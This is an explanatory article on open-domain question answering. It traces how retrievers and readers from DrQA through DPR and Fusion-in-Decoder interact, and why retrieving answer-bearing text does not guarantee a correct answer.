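# Retrievers and Readers in Open-Domain Question Answering: Why Retrieving the Answer Does Not Guarantee a Correct Answer

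## The task and the two-stage design

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a question from a large collection of text, such as the whole of Wikipedia, without being told which text contains the answer. Most questions ask for facts, and the answers are short, such as a name, a date, or a number. Systems usually work in two stages. A *retriever* selects a few texts from the collection for the question, and a *reader* produces an answer from the question and those texts.

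A typical question in *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, the Allied attempt in the Second World War to capture islands in the Aegean Sea. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. An article on the campaign contains everything a system needs to answer, since it describes the failed campaign as the inspiration for both a 1957 novel and the film of the same name. But the system is given only the question and has to find that article among millions.

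In a reading comprehension test, by contrast, the right text comes with the question. The best-known is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write questions about it and highlight the answers. For example, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" comes with a paragraph on precipitation, and the system only has to copy out the word "gravity".

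Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cite a drop in correct answers on SQuAD from above 80% to below 40% when the paragraph is taken away. Search is probably not the only cause, because the crowdworkers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, and some make little sense without it. For example, nobody can tell which university "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is about.

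### Why a cheap search comes first

Most systems split the collection into *passages*, short blocks of text that serve as the unit of search. Karpukhin and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A neural reader compares the words of the question with the words of the passage, so it cannot start until the question arrives, and it must run separately on every passage. At a hundredth of a second per passage, reading the whole collection for one question would take about 58 hours.

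A retriever avoids this by using a cruder comparison that allows most of the computing to be done beforehand. In Karpukhin and colleagues' system, a neural network turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers in advance. When a question comes in, a second network turns it into a list of the same length, and the system finds the passages whose lists are most similar. Richer comparisons process the question and passage together from the start, so they can't be precomputed for a whole collection.

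The *top k* are the k highest-ranked texts that the retriever returns, where k is far smaller than the number of texts in the collection. DrQA, the 2017 system that set the pattern for later ones, retrieved 5 whole articles, while Karpukhin and colleagues typically used 20 to 100 passages. An *extractive reader* then copies its answer from one of these texts, while a *generative reader* writes the answer itself. DrQA's reader was extractive and copied a span of at most about 16 words. When the reader is a generative language model, the design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

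The drawback is that the reader cannot recover texts the retriever missed. If none of the k texts contains the answer, even a perfect extractive reader cannot extract it, and a generative reader can only rely on what it learned in training.

### Before 2017

Searching first and extracting an answer afterwards is an old approach. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, added a track for question answering. According to NIST's *Overview*, this was the first large-scale evaluation of question answering systems not limited to one subject, and the most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. Simple word matching was enough when a response could be as long as a paragraph (250 bytes). A 50-byte limit called for more sophisticated processing, because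 finding the text around an answer was easier than isolating the answer.

IBM's DeepQA, the architecture behind the Watson system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used a much more elaborate version of this plan. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe a first search that aimed to miss as little as possible and put the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. A lightweight filter cut the candidates to roughly 100, and more than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence for each. According to the paper, if the right answer never became a candidate, the system had "no hope of answering the question".

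DeepQA also drew on encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire, literary works and databases. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) point out that such a system relies heavily on redundancy, since the same fact appears in several sources and misreading one of them matters less. They built DrQA to work from Wikipedia alone, where the evidence may appear only once.

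An early experiment from the Watson project shows that a system can get most questions wrong even when its text collection contains the answers. IBM tested PIQUANT, its previous question answering system, on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, using a collection that contained the answers to more than 90% of them. PIQUANT got 13% right. This result doesn't show that the reading stage was at fault, because PIQUANT's search may have missed the relevant texts. Ferrucci and colleagues add that the collection did not necessarily justify the answers it contained.

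### Containing an answer and supporting it

An *answer-bearing passage* contains the text of an accepted answer, whether or not it supports that answer to the question. Joshi and colleagues give an example that contains the answer without supporting it, a sentence that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American war film and names its director. The sentence doesn't mention the Dodecanese Campaign, so nobody could answer the question from it. A *gold passage* is one that annotators marked as supporting the answer, such as the SQuAD paragraph on precipitation for the answer "gravity".

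Joshi and colleagues automatically gathered documents and kept those that contained the answer string. A human annotator then tried to answer questions from these documents, abstaining when the necessary facts were missing. The annotator correctly answered 79.6% of 986 questions from Wikipedia documents and 75.3% of 1,345 from web pages. So for a fifth to a quarter of the questions, the answer string was present but the annotator did not reach the correct answer. The documents in the dataset average 2,895 words. A 100-word passage has much less room for supporting facts, so the share may well be higher for passages of that length.

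*Answer recall at k* is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k texts contains an accepted answer. If an accepted answer appears in the first 20 passages for 780 of 1,000 questions, answer recall at 20 is 78%. The measure requires only that the answer appear in the text, so the sentence about the film's director would count. A stricter test requires *sufficient context*, which is text with enough information to give a definite answer.

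### Scores and test conditions

*Exact match* is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer after minor normalisation, such as lowercasing and dropping punctuation and articles. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the system's words that also occur in the accepted answer, and R the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

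Suppose the accepted answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring "the", two of the system's four words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the system is scored against the one that matches best.

Rajpurkar and colleagues took this pair of phrases from disagreements among their crowdworkers. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on the SQuAD test set, and harmless mismatches like this one explain most of the shortfall. An answer can therefore fail exact match even though a person would accept it.

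In a *closed-book condition*, the model answers without retrieved text, so its correct answers come from its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can answer from training alone. A language model may well name *The Guns of Navarone* without reading anything. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions that require a chain of reasoning, discarded about a quarter of the candidates for the first question in a chain because models came close enough to the right answer with no text to read. Those models were from 2021, and current models can answer far more this way.

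An *oracle condition* gives the reader the supporting evidence, so retrieval errors are impossible. The original SQuAD is an example. A wrong answer under this condition comes from the reader, unless the question or the scoring is at fault.

### The datasets

The way people wrote the questions affects how hard the search is. Crowdworkers who write questions while looking at a paragraph tend to reuse its words, which Karpukhin and colleagues suspect gives keyword search a clear advantage on SQuAD. Someone who types a question into a search engine has not seen the text that answers it. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses real Google queries, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". Annotators received a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short one ("jet-black") where the page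 had them. They found a long answer for 49% of the queries.

Other datasets consist of *multi-hop questions*, which require combining facts from two or more places. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs, usually with a hyperlink between them, and asked them to write a question that required both. One question is about the earlier band of a musician in the rock group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other gives the band, Malfunkshun.

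HotpotQA has two settings. In the full-wiki setting, the system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. In the distractor setting, it receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled together with eight *distractors*, retrieved paragraphs that do not support the answer but are often on the same topic. Retrieval cannot fail there, but the reader still has to pick out the right paragraphs.

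In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built 2WikiMultiHopQA. They generated its questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, rather than having crowdworkers write them. For example, facts about Abraham Lincoln's mother and her father produce a question about his maternal grandfather. Trivedi and colleagues chained existing single-hop questions together and had crowdworkers word each chain as one question. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about the first president (Sam Nujoma) with one about his successor (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

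| Dataset | Questions | Origin of the questions | Marked supporting text | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | 107,785 | Crowdworkers with a paragraph in view | The paragraph | No |
| TriviaQA (2017) | 95,956 | Trivia enthusiasts, independently of any evidence | None; documents that contain the answer string | Not by design |
| HotpotQA (2018) | 112,779 | Crowdworkers with two paragraphs in view | Sentences | Mostly |
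| Natural Questions (2019) | 323,045 | Google users | Usually a paragraph, if the page has an answer | No |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) | 192,606 | Templates filled from Wikidata | Sentences and database facts | Yes |
| MuSiQue (2021) | 24,814 | Single-hop questions in chains, reworded by crowdworkers | One paragraph per hop, among 20 | Yes, 2 to 4 hops |

Yang and colleagues judged 92% of a sample of HotpotQA's development questions to be multi-hop. Trivedi and colleagues object that a question can look multi-hop even though a model can answer it in a single step. One HotpotQA question asks, in effect, for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut.

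Ho and colleagues ran a model built for single-hop reading on their 192,606 questions, and it answered 154,878 correctly. They kept those for training and drew the development and test sets from the rest.

Such shortcuts distort a model's score. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes a chain of k steps with probability at most p^k, which is about 0.66 for p = 0.9 and four steps. A model that can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability 0.7 scores higher, and its score does not fall as the chains get longer. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues therefore tried to keep only questions whose last step a trained model could not answer when the earlier answer was masked. Only 26.5% of the candidate last steps passed this filter. A correct answer on HotpotQA is thus weaker evidence that a reader combined two facts than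 a correct answer on MuSiQue.

Recent papers still use all three multi-hop datasets. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions, *ConRAG* (2026) uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 questions from HotpotQA.

Early results on SQuAD, the simplest of these datasets, showed that a reader can fail even when it has the right text. Rajpurkar and colleagues' baseline, a statistical model with hand-designed features, was always given the right paragraph. It picked the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time, but its final answer was an exact match only 40% of the time. Readers have improved greatly since then, but a two-stage system still depends on both stages.

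## The DrQA system of 2017

DrQA has two stages, the Document Retriever and the Document Reader. Chen and colleagues illustrate them with the question "How many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933?" The retriever selects five articles from 5,075,182 English Wikipedia articles. The reader, a neural network, then returns the highest-scoring span of text in any of those five articles' paragraphs, "833,500".

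DrQA searches articles from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues kept only the plain text, without lists or figures, so the system cannot find an answer that appears only in a list.

### The retriever

The retriever involves no machine learning. It turns each article into a long vector with one number per term, and does the same with the question. An article ranks highly when its large numbers fall on the same terms as the question's. The numbers are TF-IDF weights (term frequency, inverse document frequency), which are high for a term that is common in the article and rare in the rest of the collection. The organisers of a later question answering competition adapted DrQA's code, and their repository, *README for retrieval-based baselines*, contains the exact formula for the weight:

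log(tf + 1) × log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here tf is the number of times the term occurs in the article, N is the number of articles, and n is the number of articles that contain the term. With N = 5,075,182, the second factor is about 11.5 for a term in 50 articles and 1.4 for a term in a million articles. The second factor would be negative for a term in more than half of all articles, so the code sets it to 0. Because the first factor is logarithmic, 30 mentions of a term count only about five times as much as one.

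Counting single words ignores their order, so a question about New Hampshire also matches an article that mentions the English county of Hampshire and uses the word "new" somewhere else. DrQA therefore counts *bigrams* (pairs of neighbouring words) as terms too. The collection has 9,008,962 distinct words, so there are about 81 trillion possible pairs, which creates a storage problem. To limit storage, DrQA uses a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns any string to one of 2^24 (16,777,216) bins, and stores a count per bin. This keeps the vectors at a fixed length, but unrelated terms sometimes share a bin and their counts are added together.

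Chen and colleagues tested the retriever on four sets of questions. The first was SQuAD's development questions, without the paragraphs. CuratedTREC draws on the TREC question answering tracks of 1999 to 2002. WebQuestions takes its questions from Google's search suggestions and its answers from the Freebase database. WikiMovies contains questions about films. The table shows answer recall at 5, in percent.

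| Test set | Questions | Wikipedia's own search | DrQA, single words | DrQA, with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10,570 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| CuratedTREC | 694 | 81.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| WikiMovies | 9,952 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 70.3 |

Bigrams help far more on WikiMovies than on the other datasets, probably because many film titles are phrases made of ordinary words. They slightly hurt results on WebQuestions. Chen and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and a comparison of averaged word vectors, but both did worse than their method.

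These figures are generous because retrieval is scored on whole articles. For example, one SQuAD question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire contained in the 17th century, and the answer is "32". Any long article containing "32" would count as a success.

### The reader

The reader processes one paragraph at a time. It first represents each *token* (a word or punctuation mark) as a vector made of four kinds of features.

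The first is a *word embedding*, a list of 300 numbers that represents the word's meaning. Chen and colleagues took these from GloVe, a set of embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. During training, they adjusted only the embeddings of the 1,000 most frequent question words, because words such as "what" and "how" matter a great deal in this task.

The next three features, for *exact match*, are yes-or-no values that record whether the token also occurs in the question in its original form, in lower case, or as a lemma (its dictionary form, so that "spoke" matches "speak").

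The *token features* are the token's part of speech, its named-entity type (whether it belongs to the name of a person, a place and so on) and its normalised frequency.

Finally, an *aligned question embedding* catches matches between similar but different words, such as "car" and "vehicle". For paragraph token pᵢ, the reader computes a weight for every question word qⱼ:

aᵢⱼ = exp(α(E(pᵢ)) · α(E(qⱼ))) / Σₖ exp(α(E(pᵢ)) · α(E(qₖ)))

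E looks up the word embedding, and α is a single trained neural network layer. For each paragraph token, the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1, and the feature is the weighted average of the question's embeddings, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ E(qⱼ). For the token "vehicle", this average would lie close to the embedding of "car" if the question contains "car".

The vectors then pass through a three-layer bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a text token by token and keeps a running summary of what came before. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends, so the output for a token reflects the words on either side. Each layer produces 128 numbers per direction, and DrQA concatenates the outputs of all three layers into a vector hᵢ of 768 numbers for each token i.

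The question goes through a separate LSTM, which uses only word embeddings and gives an output rⱼ for each question word. The reader combines these into one vector q, with more weight on the more important words:

bⱼ = exp(w · rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(w · rₖ)

q = Σⱼ bⱼ rⱼ

Training sets the vector w, and with it which kinds of question word count most.

Two classifiers then score each token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer:

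P_start(i) ∝ exp(hᵢ Wₛ q)

P_end(i) ∝ exp(hᵢ Wₑ q)

Wₛ and Wₑ are matrices learned in training. Each score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the products of every number in hᵢ with every number in q, with the weights taken from the matrix. The reader returns the span from token i to token i′ with the highest P_start(i) × P_end(i′). The end may not come before the start or more than 15 tokens after it.

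Chen and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing them and retraining. The full reader had a token F1 of 78.8 on SQuAD's development set. Removing the token features lowered F1 by 0.8 points. Removing either exact match or the aligned embedding lowered it by 1.5 points, but removing both lowered it to 59.4. Each feature can apparently compensate for the loss of the other. Without either, the LSTM processes the paragraph with no information about the question, which the model uses only in the final scoring step.

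### Comparing answers from different paragraphs

DrQA has to choose one span from all the paragraphs in five articles. A *softmax* turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Applying it to each paragraph separately and then taking the span with the highest probability can select the wrong span, as a small example shows.

Suppose paragraph A has three candidate tokens with scores 5, 4 and 4, and paragraph B has three with scores 2, −3 and −3. The best token in each gets these probabilities:

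A: e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴ + e⁴) = 148.4 / 257.6 = 0.58

B: e² / (e² + e⁻³ + e⁻³) = 7.39 / 7.49 = 0.99

B's best token has the higher probability, even though its score is lower than that of every token in A. The 0.99 means only that the other tokens in B have much lower scores. A softmax within a paragraph measures how likely a token is, assuming the answer is somewhere in that paragraph, and this assumption is false for most retrieved paragraphs.

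DrQA therefore skips the division and compares the exponentials directly. In the example, A wins by 148.4 to 7.39.

But the raw scores aren't reliable either, because nothing in training keeps the scores of different paragraphs on a common scale. Chen and colleagues trained the reader on one paragraph at a time, and the training objective depends only on the probabilities within that paragraph, which stay the same if a constant is added to every score. If B's scores were 12, 7 and 7 instead of 2, −3 and −3, its best token would still have a probability of 0.99, but B would now beat A.

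Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, point this out and add that such a reader is trained only on paragraphs that contain an answer. It can do well in training by finding a phrase of the right type, since there is usually a correct one nearby. On a paragraph with no answer, the same strategy produces a confident mistake. They trained a paragraph-level reader on SQuAD and found several such cases. For "Who was Warsz?", the correct "nobleman" in one paragraph got a lower score than "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" in another, about famous people born in Warsaw. For a question about the number of tree species in the rainforest, the reader scored 1,160,000, an area in square miles, above the correct 1,100. When they ran this reader over whole articles, its accuracy began to fall once it had read more than two paragraphs.

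Facebook Research's *DrQA* shows three sample questions that the released software answers correctly, with widely varying scores. The answer to "What is question answering?" scores 1,917.8, while the answer to a question about the winning pitcher in the 1956 World Series scores about 4.5 million. DrQA never has to compare scores across questions, but these examples show that a correct answer has no typical score. Chen and colleagues list training on paragraphs independently first among the things to improve, and later systems trained readers on several passages together.

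### Distant supervision

The reader can train directly on SQuAD's paragraphs, but the other three datasets contain only questions and answers. To train on them, Chen and colleagues used *distant supervision*, which automatically creates training examples by finding text that contains the known answer and treating it as if an annotator had marked it.

For each question, they took the retriever's top five articles. They discarded every paragraph that lacked an exact match for the answer or was shorter than 25 or longer than 1,500 characters. If the question contained named entities, they also dropped paragraphs that did not mention them. In the remaining paragraphs, they counted the words and bigrams that the question shared with a 20-token window around each occurrence of the answer. They kept up to five paragraphs with the most overlap, and dropped the question if no paragraph had any overlap.

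For "What part of the atom did Chadwick discover?", this procedure found a paragraph on isotopes that mentions James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932. That paragraph supports the answer, but the filters only make such support more likely and don't guarantee it. Even a good paragraph can contain mentions of the answer that don't support it, as an example from Clark and Gardner shows. Their question asks which British general died at Khartoum in 1885, and the passage names Gordon several times. Only one mention is in the sentence about the killing, while another is in a sentence about historians' view that he defied orders. A system that labels every occurrence of "Gordon" as correct trains the reader partly on the wrong evidence.

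The yield differs a lot between datasets.

| Dataset | Training questions | Distantly supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 71,231 |
| CuratedTREC | 1,486 | 3,464 |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 4,602 |
| WikiMovies | 96,185 | 36,301 |

A question can produce up to five examples, which is why CuratedTREC has more examples than questions. In WikiMovies, at least 62% of the questions produced none. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to SQuAD by looking for its answers outside the original paragraphs, and about half of those examples came from articles that SQuAD does not use.

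They then trained the reader in three ways. The first used only SQuAD's own paragraphs. The second (*fine-tuning*) continued training that reader on the distantly supervised examples of one dataset at a time. The third (*multitask* training) trained a single reader on SQuAD and all the distantly supervised examples together.

### Results on the whole of Wikipedia

When given the right paragraph, the reader reached 69.5% exact match on SQuAD's development set and 70.0% on the test set. This beat every published result at the time and came close to the top of the public leaderboard, where the best single model had 71.3%.

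For the full system, Chen and colleagues simplified the reader by leaving out the part-of-speech features, named-entity features and lemma matches, which had not improved results in this setting. On WebQuestions and WikiMovies, they also restricted answers to a list of candidates, such as the 1.6 million entity names in Freebase. The table gives the exact match, in percent, of the system's top-ranked answer. The last column is YodaQA, an open-source system modelled on DeepQA that also uses databases such as Freebase.

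| Test set | SQuAD training only | With fine-tuning | Multitask | YodaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 27.1 | 28.4 | 29.8 | not reported |
| CuratedTREC | 19.7 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 31.3 |
| WebQuestions | 11.8 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| WikiMovies | 24.5 | 34.3 | 36.5 | not reported |

Distant supervision helped most, by 6 to 12 points, on the three datasets that differ most from SQuAD. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this gain to having more training examples that resemble the test questions, since fine-tuning on one dataset alone produces most of it. Multitask training improves results slightly on three of the four datasets and lets one model handle all of them. YodaQA's large lead on WebQuestions is unsurprising, since the answers to those questions come from Freebase, which YodaQA uses.

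Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. After Facebook Research rewrote the code, the multitask reader's published score fell from 20.7 to 18.5 on WebQuestions and rose from 25.4 to 27.2 on CuratedTREC.

### From one paragraph to all of Wikipedia

On the same SQuAD questions, the reader's exact match was 69.5% with the right paragraph and 49.4% with the right article. With all of Wikipedia to search, it fell to 27.1%, or 29.8% with multitask training, even though the retriever found an article containing the answer for 77.8% of the questions.

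Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that many wrong answers come from sentences on the same topic as the question. Clark and Gardner's reader made this kind of mistake when asked for the weight of the first lunar module. The correct answer was 15,000 kg, but the reader gave a higher score to a sentence elsewhere in the article that gives a module's weight as 5,560 kg. A paragraph-level reader can compare the two sentences only by its raw scores.

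A very small error rate per paragraph is enough to produce a large drop in the reader's score. *Weaver* (Raison, Mazaré et al., 2018) reports that the articles are on average 40 times as long as the paragraphs. Suppose each of the 39 other paragraphs has an independent 0.9% chance of containing a span that outscores the correct one. The correct answer would then remain the top-scoring span with a probability of 0.991³⁹, or about 0.70, and the score would fall from 69.5% to 49%. This simple model ignores everything else that changes between the two tests, but it shows how a reader that does well on single paragraphs can fail on long texts.

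The second explanation is that many SQuAD questions are ambiguous without their paragraph, which Chen and colleagues think accounts for a large part of the drop. Clark and Gardner measured this ambiguity by labelling 500 random SQuAD training questions by hand. They judged 67.4% understandable on their own. Another 22.6% made sense to someone who knew the article's title, such as "What individual is the school named after?" for the article on Harvard University. The remaining 10% needed the paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?"

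These shares allow a rough estimate of how many of the lost points ambiguity can explain. If ambiguous questions are otherwise as easy as the rest, and the reader gets all of them wrong without the context they need, the 10% that need the paragraph would account for about 7 of the 20 points lost between paragraph and article. The 22.6% that need the title would account for about 12 of the 22 points lost between the article and all of Wikipedia. The total is about 19 of the 42 points lost. The real figure is probably lower, because a reader can sometimes answer a vague question correctly.

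Part of the first drop also comes from the test itself. Chen and colleagues used newer versions of the articles than SQuAD did, and editors had changed some of them since the crowdworkers wrote their questions. These versions also contained paragraphs that SQuAD's creators had filtered out. Clark and Gardner's best reader reached 64.1% exact match on articles pieced together from SQuAD's own paragraphs, and 59.1% on the articles from Chen and colleagues.

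Raison and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much of the drop a better reader can recover. They kept DrQA's retriever and improved its reader. Using newer word vectors and reading the article as one continuous text raised exact match given the article from 49.4% to 59.1%. Training on whole articles instead of single paragraphs raised it to 64.7%. On all of Wikipedia, this reader scored 39.5%, up from 27.1% for the original. They also built a new reader, Weaver, which scored 74.1% given the paragraph and 67.0% given the article. This 7-point drop is about what the ambiguity estimate predicts, which suggests that training can remove most of the topical mistakes within an article.

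Raison and colleagues varied the number of retrieved articles and found that DrQA's original reader scored highest with 10, while Weaver continued to improve up to 25. Additional articles can only raise the share of questions for which the answer is present, so beyond 10 the extra wrong spans must have hurt DrQA's score more than the extra right ones helped it.

The scores are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) that the fall to 27.1% was largely due to errors by the TF-IDF retriever. Nearly half of the fall, 20 of 42 points, occurred even when the reader was given the correct article and the retriever played no part. Raison and colleagues then gained 12 points on all of Wikipedia without changing how the retriever ranks articles. The retriever does limit DrQA, since it missed the answer for more than a fifth of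 the SQuAD questions, but dividing the errors exactly between the retriever and the reader requires a separate calculation.

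## Later retrievers and readers

DrQA's retriever passes five articles to the reader but not the scores used to rank them, and the reader scores each paragraph independently. Later systems changed what the reader receives from the retriever, and some also used the reader's mistakes to train the retriever.

### Retrieval with learned vectors

A keyword search such as DrQA's can only match words that appear in both the question and the text. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One good passage says Sala Baker is known for playing the villain Sauron, but a keyword search can't match "villain" with "bad guy".

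Their retriever, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), compares learned vectors instead. The networks that encode the question (E_Q) and the passages (E_P) both start as copies of BERT, a neural network that Google pretrained by having it fill in missing words in a large body of text. The similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds up the results:

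sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training adjusts both encoders so that a question's vector is more similar to the passage that answers it (p⁺) than to irrelevant passages (p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻). The loss for one question is

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ⁻))) ]

The fraction is the probability that the retriever assigns to the right passage, so the loss approaches 0 as that probability approaches 1.

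The choice of irrelevant passages, called *negatives*, makes a large difference. DPR trains on batches of questions and uses the gold passages of the other questions in the batch as negatives (*in-batch negatives*). In a batch of 128 questions, each question gets 127 negatives this way, and encoding only 128 passages yields 16,384 question–passage pairs. Karpukhin and colleagues also add one *hard negative* per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer, and use it as a negative for every question in the batch.

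On the development questions of Natural Questions, answer recall at 20 was 63.1% with seven gold passages from the whole training set as negatives. Using seven in-batch negatives instead raised it to 69.1%, using 127 raised it to 73.0%, and adding the hard negatives raised it to 78.0%.

On the test questions, recall at 20 was 78.4% for DPR and 59.1% for BM25. At 100 passages the gap was smaller, 85.4% against 73.7%. BM25, which matches keywords, still has an advantage with rare names. For "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", it found a passage that names the actor, Paul Kaye, while DPR returned one about an unrelated Norwegian actor. BM25 also scored higher on SQuAD, 68.8% against 63.2%.

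With the same type of reader, replacing BM25 with DPR raised exact match on Natural Questions from 32.6% to 41.5%. Recall rose by 19 points at 20 passages and by 12 points at 100, which produced a gain of 9 points in correct answers.

### Making scores comparable across passages

DrQA's reader had no common scale for spans from different paragraphs. Clark and Gardner fixed this with *shared normalisation*. Their reader still processes each paragraph separately, but in training the softmax divides by a sum over all the paragraphs sampled for the question. If s_ap is the score of token a in paragraph p, the probability that the answer starts there is

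exp(s_ap) / Σⱼ Σᵢ exp(s_ij)

where j runs over the paragraphs and i over the tokens in each.

In the earlier example, paragraph A contains the answer and its tokens score 5, 4 and 4, while paragraph B's tokens score 12, 7 and 7. A softmax within A gives the correct token a probability of 0.58 whatever B's scores are, so the loss doesn't push B's scores down. Shared normalisation takes the softmax over both paragraphs, and the probability falls to 148.4 / 165,206, or about 0.0009. The loss rises from 0.55 to 7.0, and training lowers B's scores. Including paragraphs without an answer also trains the reader not to choose a phrase only because it is of the right type.

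Clark and Gardner compared shared normalisation with three other methods, including joining the paragraphs into one text and adding a "no answer" option. On whole SQuAD articles, shared normalisation was the only method whose accuracy did not fall as the reader processed more paragraphs. It lowered accuracy on single paragraphs by less than half a point.

They also changed how the reader learns from noisy labels, such as the several mentions of "Gordon" in the Khartoum passage. Their loss uses the total probability of all the matching spans, so the reader can favor whichever mention fits the question best. This change alone raised a baseline reader's exact match on TriviaQA's web documents from 50.2% to 56.2%.

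DPR's reader uses a separate score to compare passages. BERT reads the question together with each retrieved passage and produces a matrix Pᵢ for passage i, with one row per token. The first row summarises the whole passage, and P̂ collects these summary vectors as its columns. The reader then computes

P_start,i(s) = softmax(Pᵢ w_start)ₛ

P_end,i(t) = softmax(Pᵢ w_end)ₜ

P_selected(i) = softmax(P̂ᵀ w_selected)ᵢ

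where the three w vectors are learned. The first two formulas compare tokens within one passage, and the third compares passages. The answer is the span with the highest P_start × P_end in the passage with the highest P_selected. For training, Karpukhin and colleagues combined one passage that contains the answer with 23 that don't, all from the retriever's top 100.

The selection score is in effect a reranker, a second and more careful ranking of the retrieved passages. The drawback is that the answer depends on a single passage. If five other passages all point to a different answer, the reader does not combine their support.

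### Reading many passages at once

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduces Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader that combines evidence from all the retrieved passages. It uses T5, a pretrained generative model in which an *encoder* turns the input text into vectors and a *decoder* uses those vectors to write the output word by word. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. The decoder then uses the vectors of all the passages to write each word.

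Encoding the passages separately takes far less computation, because the encoder compares every token with every other token in its input. For 100 passages of 250 tokens each, one joint input would require 25,000² = 625 million comparisons per layer, while separate inputs require 100 × 250² = 6.25 million.

Fusion-in-Decoder reached 48.2% exact match on Natural Questions with 220 million parameters and 51.4% with 770 million. Both models used DPR's retriever, so the improvement over DPR's 41.5% came from the reader. Going from 10 passages to 100 added 3.5 points, whereas most extractive readers peak at around 10 to 20 passages. But the reader has to learn to handle many passages. When Izacard and Grave tested models with 100 passages per question, one trained with 5 passages scored 37.8% on the development questions, and one trained with 100 scored 46.5%.

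Today the reader is usually a general language model not trained on the retriever's output. The system puts the passages and the question into the model's input, the *prompt*, and the model writes an answer. This works with any search engine and requires no training examples. The model can also use one passage to interpret another, which Fusion-in-Decoder's encoder cannot do. But as in DrQA, the reader again gets little from the retriever besides the passages, since the retriever's scores usually affect only their order.

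### Whether the retriever only saves time

A reader processes the question and passage together, so in principle it can estimate relevance better than a retriever that compares two vectors. On this view the retriever is only a fast approximation of the reader, and a system with unlimited computing power would run the reader on every passage.

Yang and Seo (2020) tested this in *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?* by giving DPR's reader between 1 and 2,000 passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Accuracy peaked at 30 passages and then fell steadily, much as DrQA's reader had got worse beyond 10 articles. The retriever had therefore been filtering out passages that would have led the reader to wrong answers.

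The reader's training might have caused the decline, since the retriever was trained on far more negatives, and more random ones. To test this, Yang and Seo retrained the reader. Accuracy peaked at 5 passages when the negatives were random, and at 40 when they used 67 negatives instead of 23, but it still declined after the peak in both cases. They suggest that the retriever is good at searching a very large space, and the reader at telling difficult candidates apart in a small one. They also trained the retriever to imitate the reader's ranking of passages, which improved both recall and final accuracy, especially when the system used only the top passage.

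This is good evidence about extractive readers of that period, but even 67 negatives is far fewer than 2,000 passages. Fusion-in-Decoder kept improving up to 100 passages, so the best number of passages depends on the reader as well as the retriever.

### Training both stages together

DPR trains its retriever to find passages that people marked as relevant or that contain the answer, without using any signal about whether a passage helped the reader. Joint training adds this signal by adjusting the retriever according to the final answer.

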